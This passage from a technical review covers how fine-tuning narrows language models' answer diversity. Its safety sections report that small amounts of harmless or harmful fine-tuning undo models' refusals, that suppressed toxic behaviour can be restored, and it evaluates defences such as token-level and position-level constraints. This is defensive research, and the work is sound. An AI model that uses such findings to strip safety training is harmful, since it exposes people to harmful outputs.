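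By this reasoning, a developer who wants varied answers should keep the penalty strong where answers branch. The method in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* does nearly the reverse, because it loosens the penalty where the old model was unsure of its prediction, which is often where answers branch. The method is meant to help the model explore during training, but even if it does, the trained model may still give a narrower range of answers.

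Neither Slocum and colleagues nor GX-Chen and colleagues tried a β that varies by position. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) comes closer, with a token-level penalty that stops a model from discarding plausible but improbable tokens. It reports that this works better than penalizing any departure from the protected distribution, but it compares performance rather than the variety of answers. The predicted link between a local β and variety has therefore not been tested directly.

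### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

To find out when variety disappears in practice, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers release a checkpoint after each stage of training, and the checkpoints form three lineages:

- Think learns to write out its reasoning. Its SFT uses about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.
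- Instruct goes through the same three stages but answers directly, and its SFT data come from more sources.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

The researchers generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They removed any written reasoning and measured the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

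| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 distinct answers to 1.8. Mostly the content narrowed, while the wording stayed varied or became more so. In Think's stories, a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An automated judge still preferred both Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

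The sharpening formula doesn't predict this pattern because SFT caused Think's entire net loss of variety, and the formula doesn't cover SFT, which has neither a reward nor a KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think learned the narrow style of its two teacher models.

DPO reduced Instruct's variety by 23 points and Think's by only 4. Think had less variety left to lose, but that explains only part of the difference, because DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained (11%, compared with 37% for Instruct). Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO produces only small gradients when a model's answers already vary little. But at the first update the trained model equals its reference, so the common factor that scales each pair's gradient is β/2 regardless of how varied the answers are. The gradient could still be small if the two answers in a pair are so alike that their contributions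 to it nearly cancel.

Olmo's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty (β = 0), yet Think gained a little variety at this stage and RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety. This conflicts with what one might expect, which is that collapse would be most severe without a penalty. The result about equal rewards partly resolves the conflict, because a checkable reward doesn't favour one correct answer over another. RL-Zero also learned less, solving 50% to 61% of the grade-school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

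One could probably fit the formula to the DPO and reinforcement learning results afterwards, given the reward gaps and reference probabilities for each task. But the objective alone doesn't provide those values, and the loss of variety depended heavily on the data and the starting model.

### What the checkpoints can't separate

Karouzos and colleagues observed models that others had trained, so the lineages differ in several ways at once. Most awkwardly, Instruct's SFT starts from the Think model after Think's SFT, when it had only 38% of the base model's variety. Instruct's SFT raised that figure to 62%. The table shows this stage as a 38-point loss because it compares the result with the base model, but the stage itself raised variety by 24 points. Nobody can tell from these checkpoints what the same data would have done to the base model.

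The DPO stages used different preference pairs and different starting models, and each lineage is a single training history at one model size. The comparison shows that models trained with the same sequence of methods can lose variety at different stages, but it can't establish how much of the difference comes from the data.

RL-Zero is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that removing the KL penalty can help preserve variety, because Think and Instruct also had no penalty during reinforcement learning. Unlike them, RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO.

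Karouzos and colleagues tested whether written reasoning leads a model to the same answer each time. They made the Think models skip it by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18 points on grade-school maths and 32 on geometry, but variety hardly changed. The largest reported gain in embedding distance was 0.046, for stories. The researchers conclude that the loss of variety comes from the model's weights and that changes made when the model is used can't fix it.

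The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because skipping the reasoning is only one way to prompt a model. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) cites Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method that recovered 66.8% of a base model's diversity without retraining. At least in that case, most of the missing variety was suppressed rather than erased. Similarly, a search over starting noise recovered varied pictures from frozen image generators.

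### The same method with other data

An earlier experiment by the same group avoids some of these problems because the researchers trained the models themselves. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. They measured the embedding distance between 16 summaries of each text.

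After SFT on the Reddit data, the distance was 0.46. After DPO it was 0.24, so here preference training removed about half the variety that SFT had left. After ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference loss, it was 0.32.

They also tried preference data made for the news articles. A larger teacher model wrote the preferred summary of each article, and the original human summary was the rejected one. With these data, DPO and similar methods that train on fixed answers ended at only 0.07 to 0.08. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all opened with "The article discusses". Stock phrases from this template appeared in about 10% of the summaries, close to the teacher's rate, but in only 0.2% of human ones.

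The teacher's summaries replaced the SFT data too, so the comparison doesn't isolate DPO, but it does show that the choice of data can matter more than the step from SFT to DPO. The training method also mattered. On the teacher-made data, the two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, kept distances of 0.22 and 0.25. GRPO did not keep its variety by learning less, since a judge preferred its news summaries to the human ones 80.2% of the time, compared with 78.5% for DPO. The researchers attribute the variety that PPO and GRPO kept to the KL penalty and to training on the model's own answers, which also seems to reduce forgetting.

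### How much of the lost variety was error?

A model's answers can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes. If it answers the same sum 16 times, eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones are more varied than 16 correct answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the Olmo models' loss of variety remained among correct answers only.

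| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety consisted of mistakes, while on IFEval most of it consisted of acceptable alternatives. The HumanEval result may underestimate the loss of variety among correct solutions, because it relies on embeddings designed for ordinary text. A comparison of program structure found that Think's correct solutions were rather alike. Stories and contested questions have no list of correct answers, so one can't divide the loss in the same way. Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, and some of that was probably legitimate disagreement.

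When a model's correct answers become less varied, developers gain less from sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On grade-school maths, this vote raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Much of that gap arises because Think was already 93% accurate, which left little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The vote added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for Think without its reasoning, which gave correct answers that were half as varied as the RL-Zero model's.

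### Repeated answers and false confidence

Researchers also use repeated sampling to estimate whether a model's answer is likely to be correct. They ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. Ten answers that split into groups of five, three and two have an entropy of 1.03, a sign that the model's answer may be wrong. Ten answers in one group have an entropy of zero. If training makes a model repeat one answer whether or not it is right, the entropy is zero even when the answer is wrong, and the method can't detect the mistake.

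Liu, an independent researcher, measured how often this happens on 200 questions about common misconceptions, with ten answers to each. Answers counted as the same if they shared enough pairs of letters.

| Model | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0% | 9.28 |
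| Mistral-7B after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0% | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT (Tulu 3) | 0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The two Qwen models differ greatly, but the difference reflects all of Qwen's fine-tuning, so it can't be attributed to preference training. Liu attributes the collapse to DPO based on the Mistral models, but in those models the average number of groups fell about as much with SFT (0.65) as with DPO (0.62). In the Llama models, the stages after SFT restored most of the variety that SFT had removed. Preference training therefore didn't change variety in the same direction in the Mistral and Llama families.

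The Qwen figure also depends on answer length. Liu stopped each answer after 40 tokens, and short answers have less room to differ. In a test on 50 questions, the share whose answers formed a single group was 32% at 40 tokens, 10% at 100 and 8% at 200.

When all ten answers fall into one group, the model's uncertainty about individual tokens still helps somewhat to tell wrong answers from right ones. Liu scored each measure by how often it ranks a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On these questions, repeated sampling scored exactly 0.5 and average token entropy scored 0.60. DPO had lowered this entropy too, from 1.06 to 0.78 in the Mistral models.

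Slocum and colleagues found a related problem with multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities a model assigns to the options show its confidence. DPO made these probabilities a worse guide to accuracy than they were after SFT. With a larger entropy weight α, the probabilities became a better guide than before preference training, and the models answered about as many questions correctly.

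## Is safety-relevant knowledge erased or only suppressed, and can weighting protect it?

Fine-tuning can cause two losses that matter for safety. Safety training may erase what a model learned about harmful subjects, or only suppress it by keeping it out of the model's answers. Later fine-tuning for another purpose may likewise erase or only suppress the model's refusals. Developers can easily restore suppressed refusals, but suppressed harmful knowledge can also come back.

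### What safety training leaves behind

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied the first of these losses under preference training, using DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, write less toxic text. The model kept the features that produce toxic text but learned to bypass them, and the researchers could restore the toxic behaviour. This result leaves open how long bypassed features last if training continues.

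Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, followed the process much further, though with SFT instead of preference training. They used an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what the model had to learn. Each sequence starts as one symbol and grows to 16 tokens in four rounds. In every round, each symbol splits into one of six pairs of symbols that act like synonyms. After pretraining a small transformer on this grammar, they fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. Nothing in the loss penalised the three deleted pairs.

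Deleted pairs at first made up half the pairs in the sequences the model generated, but that share soon fell almost to zero. To see what remained inside the network, Luo and colleagues replaced a kept pair in the context with a deleted synonym and compared the network's internal states. The states stayed nearly the same for orders of magnitude more training steps, so the model still interpreted the deleted pairs correctly long after it had stopped producing them. The states drifted apart only much later, and the model then got worse at continuing sequences that contained deleted pairs.

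The two phases, suppression and the loss of internal knowledge, have different causes. Adam makes each update about as large as the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. After t steps, the parameters have moved about η·t if the updates keep pointing the same way, but only about η·√t if their direction is random. The number of steps needed for a given change is therefore proportional to 1/η for steady movement and 1/η² for random drift. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates and found that the number of steps scaled as 1/η for suppression and as 1/η² for the loss of internal knowledge.

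Another test dropped wrong tokens from the loss once the model scored them far below its top token. The deleted pairs then stopped getting rarer, but the internal states decayed at the same rate as before. This is evidence against token weighting as a way to protect knowledge, because giving zero weight to already suppressed tokens doesn't help if the damage comes from noise in all the other updates.

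Two forms of regularisation did change the slow phase. One pulls the parameters θ towards their pretrained values θ₀, and the other, ordinary weight decay, pulls them towards zero:

pull to pretrained values: θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

weight decay: θ ← θ − ηλθ

Weight decay and a pull toward the pretrained values both take about 1/(ηλ) steps to have their full effect, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay or pull. That is 100,000 steps if η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1. Neither changed the early suppression. A strong pull kept the deleted pairs intact inside the network for the whole run, and a weak one delayed their erasure. Weight decay erased them sooner when it was strong enough to act before the random drift did. A developer who wants to erase harmful knowledge therefore has a reason to avoid the pull, even though it would best protect everything else.

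Their results also show how tests for erasure can mislead. When the researchers gave the fine-tuned model half a sequence that contained deleted pairs, it completed the sequence almost entirely with kept ones. Prompting alone would have suggested that the deleted pairs were gone, although the network still represented them. Relearning speed is a better test, but it can also mislead. In the one run they tested, relearning slowed while the internal states were still intact, because the deleted pairs had become steadily less probable. Even so, the model relearned the upper three levels of the grammar much faster than a new network learned them, until the slow drift removed most of that advantage.

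A test with real text had a similar result. Luo and colleagues pretrained a model of about 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, but its internal representations of French began to degrade only after about 100 steps. When bilingual training resumed, a model taken from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately, while one taken from step 1,000 or later needed nearly as much training as a model that had only ever seen English. The pattern was the same for English and Turkish. In two larger code-writing models that learned to avoid certain formatting styles, the delay between losing the behavior and losing the representations appeared only in some cases.

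In the bilingual test, 100 steps is only about 3.3 million tokens, so the "slow" phase can begin early. However, knowledge about poisons is harder to separate from other knowledge than French is, because much of it overlaps with ordinary chemistry and medicine, which other training data continue to reinforce. Safety training on a large model could therefore end in either phase, and researchers would have to examine the model to find out which.

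### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of loss in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 100 harmless examples, then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests. Two of the four models below had received extra safety training on about 10,000 examples. MMLU tests general knowledge.

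| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama, extra safety training | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, extra safety training | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

Guo and colleagues describe refusals as far more fragile than general ability. The Qwen results support this well, but the damage in Llama was less selective. Llama lost almost a third of its MMLU margin above 25%, the score expected from guessing.

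They argue that the refusals were overridden rather than erased. They first passed the network's intermediate states through its output layer to score possible next words at each layer. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of words that begin a compliant answer rose more. They also replaced the final layer's state at the first position with the state from the safety-trained model, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This result is not decisive, because the network computes its next-token scores directly from that state, so swapping it transfers nearly the whole prediction wherever in the network the change arose.

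Recovery is more informative about whether safety knowledge was erased or only suppressed. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. To tell whether these examples restored old safety training or taught it anew, we would also need to know how many a base model needs. Guo and colleagues also found that starting each answer with "I'm sorry" reduced harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training. But the same opening also made base models with no safety training much safer, so the effect may come from pretraining.

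### Holding the opening in place

Since preference and safety training change a model's predictions most at the start of an answer, Qi and colleagues tried to protect that part during later fine-tuning. Their loss for the token at position t is

−(2/β(t)) · log σ( β(t) · log R(t) )

where R(t) is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the safety-trained model, which serves as the reference. The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

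w(t) = 2 / (1 + R(t)^β(t))

Every token starts with R = 1 and therefore a weight of 1. As training makes a token more likely, its weight falls, and a large β makes it fall quickly.

| Change in the token's probability | Weight at β = 2 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as likely | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Ten times as likely | 0.02 | 0.89 |

At β = 2, training almost stops raising a token's probability once it has grown tenfold, while at β = 0.1 training continues much as in ordinary SFT. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. These settings slow changes to an opening refusal but leave the model free to learn the rest of the answer.

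The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers, followed by the score on the new task if there was one.

| Fine-tuning data | Standard SFT | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4%; 51.7 | 3.2%; 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4%; 99.1 | 3.2%; 98.5 |
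| School maths | 3.3%; 41.7 | 2.0%; 37.4 |

The constraint prevented most of the damage with little loss of performance, except in maths, where the model's improvement was about a quarter smaller. Gemma needed less protection because standard SFT on harmless data hardly weakened its refusals. The constraint kept its rate of harmful answers at 1.9% even after training on harmful examples.

This success supports the idea that the opening of an answer decides whether a model refuses. But the method protects a shallow defence without deepening it. When an answer had already begun to comply, the original Llama chat model completed it harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases. Qi and colleagues reduced this to between 3% and 5% with their other method, which trains the model to return to a refusal partway through an answer. The resulting model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

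### Protecting words instead of positions

Two later methods protect particular tokens wherever they occur. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of them, PACT. It compares a safety-trained model with its base model on answers to harmful questions and picks the 50 tokens whose probability rose most on average. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma. During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty that covers only these tokens, with more weight on those whose probability rose most.

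They compared PACT with the position-based constraint on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task, then the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Method | Maths, 10% harmful data | News topics, 10% harmful data | News topics, no harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.6%; 7.0% | 83.2%; 7.0% | 83.2%; 7.0% |
| Standard SFT | 81.7%; 94.5% | 89.9%; 95.0% | 90.9%; 8.0% |
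| Position-based constraint | 56.0%; 80.0% | 89.3%; 45.5% | 90.2%; 7.5% |
| PACT | 80.9%; 29.5% | 89.1%; 13.5% | 88.6%; 6.0% |

PACT protected refusals better whenever the data contained harmful examples. When the data contained none, there was little to protect, and PACT lowered accuracy by about two points. The position-based constraint did far worse here than in Qi and colleagues' experiments, especially in maths, where the model learned nothing and still lost most of its refusals. The constraint may need different settings for this model or for LoRA's small set of added parameters.

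Wang and colleagues added the parts of PACT one at a time on the news task with 10% harmful data, and their results suggest that the method's lead does not come from its choice of tokens.

| Version | Harmful answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| KL penalty on the whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
| Penalty on the 50 chosen tokens only | 69.0% |
| With weights for the chosen tokens | 51.5% |
| With a reference that ignores the prompt | 10.5% |
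| With less of that reference later in the answer | 13.5% |

Choosing which tokens to match made only a small difference on this test, and changing the reference produced the largest gain. When the training text contains a harmful answer, even the safety-trained reference model gives refusal words a low probability once it has read the request and the start of the answer, so matching its predictions at that point preserves very little. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the reference model makes without seeing the request.

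The weights may also change the behaviour they are meant to preserve. PACT applies them to the reference model's probabilities but not to those of the model in training. If two protected tokens are equally likely under the reference model and have weights of 3 and 1, the target becomes 75% and 25%. Even an unchanged model would be penalised, and training would push it towards the more heavily weighted token.

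Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, used a simpler method, safety token regularisation. It adds the squared change in the scores of one or a few refusal words at every position:

λ · Σ (current score − original score)²

After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with LoRA, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 31.7% of requests. Protecting the word "I" reduced this to 0%, and protecting "cannot" reduced it to 0.6%. In a separate comparison, the loss on held-out examples of the new task rose only from 0.79 to 0.80 or 0.81. A Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to 12.7% of requests before any fine-tuning and 47.3% after training on harmful examples alone. Protecting "I" reduced the latter figure to 13.5%, and protecting both "I" and "cannot" reduced it to 4.0%.

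Bach and Tran found that protecting randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer. This suggests that the method more likely works by slowing change in general than by protecting the words used in refusals. The network computes every token's score from the same internal state, so holding a few scores fixed at every position limits how far that state can change.

The form of the penalty supports this reading. A token's probability depends on its score relative to the other tokens' scores. If the score for "I" stays the same while the score for "Sure" rises by 5, the penalty doesn't change, but "I" becomes much less likely relative to "Sure". Refusals therefore survived even though the method doesn't directly keep their probability fixed.

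The words a model chooses as it answers affect whether the answer is harmful. When Wang and colleagues raised the scores of their 50 tokens in the Qwen base model, harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had no such effect. But blocking the 50 tokens increased harmful answers only to 41.5%, so most of the safe answers didn't depend on those words.

The methods also differ in their penalties and references, so comparing them doesn't settle whether position or vocabulary is the better target. A fair comparison would train three versions with the same penalty and reference. One would protect refusal words at every position, another would protect random words at every position, and the third would protect the whole vocabulary at the first five positions. Researchers would adjust the penalty's strength in each version until all three learned the new task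 equally well.

These tests also don't show whether the model's underlying judgement has survived, because they only count harmful answers and measure accuracy on the new task. Suppose fine-tuning blurs the model's distinction between a nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller and someone who asks how much would kill a person. If the model is still likely to say "I cannot", it might refuse both and still score perfectly on harmful requests. Pairs of similar questions, of which the model should refuse only one, would show whether it can still tell them apart.

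### When a safe direction stops being safe

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason why protection can fail. Some defences find the directions in parameter space that matter most for safety and keep fine-tuning updates out of them. This makes the inner product between the two gradients in the interference formula zero, but Springer and colleagues point out that it may not stay zero.

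Suppose a model has one parameter, a, for the new task and another, b, for safety, and both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −a − c·a·b, where c measures how strongly the two interact. At the start, the gradient for b is zero, so training changes only a. Once a has moved, b also changes, at a rate of c·a. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about c·t²/2. If the damage to safety grows with the square of b, it grows with t⁴, so training twice as long does 16 times the damage.

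Springer and colleagues prove the same law for real networks under three conditions. Safety must depend mainly on a few sensitive directions, the first updates must nearly avoid those directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend later updates towards them. The researchers call the resulting damage inevitable, but this is true only where the third condition holds. They did not measure that curvature, which takes too much computation for large models. The law also covers only the early part of training.

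Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They confirmed that sensitivity concentrates in a few directions. They also scored how far each fine-tuned model had moved along these directions. The score mostly separated the more harmful datasets from the less harmful ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. They write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of their LoRA runs on a Llama model ended at 1.10 on a five-point harmfulness scale, down from 1.11 before training.

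Guo and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea that small interactions accumulate. They fine-tuned models on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and the models still gave harmful answers to more than half of harmful requests. LoRA kept one Llama model's rate of harmful answers to 2.4% after 100 examples, but the rate reached 44.8% after 5,000. Neither result shows growth with the fourth power of time.

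The theory applies most directly to defences that choose their protected directions once, before training. The constraints on tokens recompute their penalties at every update, so they can respond as the model drifts. But during harmless fine-tuning, they usually compare the two models on conversations or maths problems, where a weakened tendency to refuse may not show. The KL law has the same gap because it also uses only new prompts. Including some harmful requests with refusals in the training data would address this gap more directly, and the ten examples that restored refusals suggest that a small number could be enough.

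### Removing pictures at some noise levels

Developers of image generators sometimes want a model to forget something permanently instead. In *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning*, Park and Park (2026) studied how to remove individual training pictures, such as a photograph whose subject asks for its deletion, rather than whole concepts, such as nudity. The usual method trains the model to denoise the unwanted picture badly at every noise level, which often makes other pictures worse too.

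They divide the 1,000 noise steps into three ranges, with boundaries at roughly 250 and 750, counting up from the clean picture. In the highest range, the kind of picture is still undecided. In the middle range, the process settles on a particular picture, and in the lowest range the model only refines it. In a toy example with points on a plane, unlearning at low noise alone damaged the other samples without removing the unwanted ones, while unlearning at middle noise worked best.

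The best noise range for unlearning also depends on how the model reproduces the picture. When Park and Park removed face photographs from a generator that takes no prompts, the training gradients changed most at middle noise. High noise matters more when a prompt triggers a memorised picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt's influence peaked at high noise and then fell, reaching its first low point at a median of step 761. Park and Park recommend unlearning at middle noise for models without prompts, at high noise for models with them, and at low noise for neither. They also filter fine detail out of the unlearning loss. They report that these changes make removal more successful and produce better pictures.

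Keeping the denoising process away from a picture may only suppress the picture rather than erase it. As the search over starting noise showed, ordinary sampling can miss pictures that a frozen generator can produce, so a model that no longer draws the photograph may still store it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that fine-tuning a text-to-image model on seemingly unrelated pictures can bring back removed concepts, much as fine-tuning on harmless text can undo refusals. To test whether the noise level matters, researchers could remove the same concept at high, middle or low noise, match the models on how rarely they draw it, and then fine-tune them all on the same ordinary pictures.
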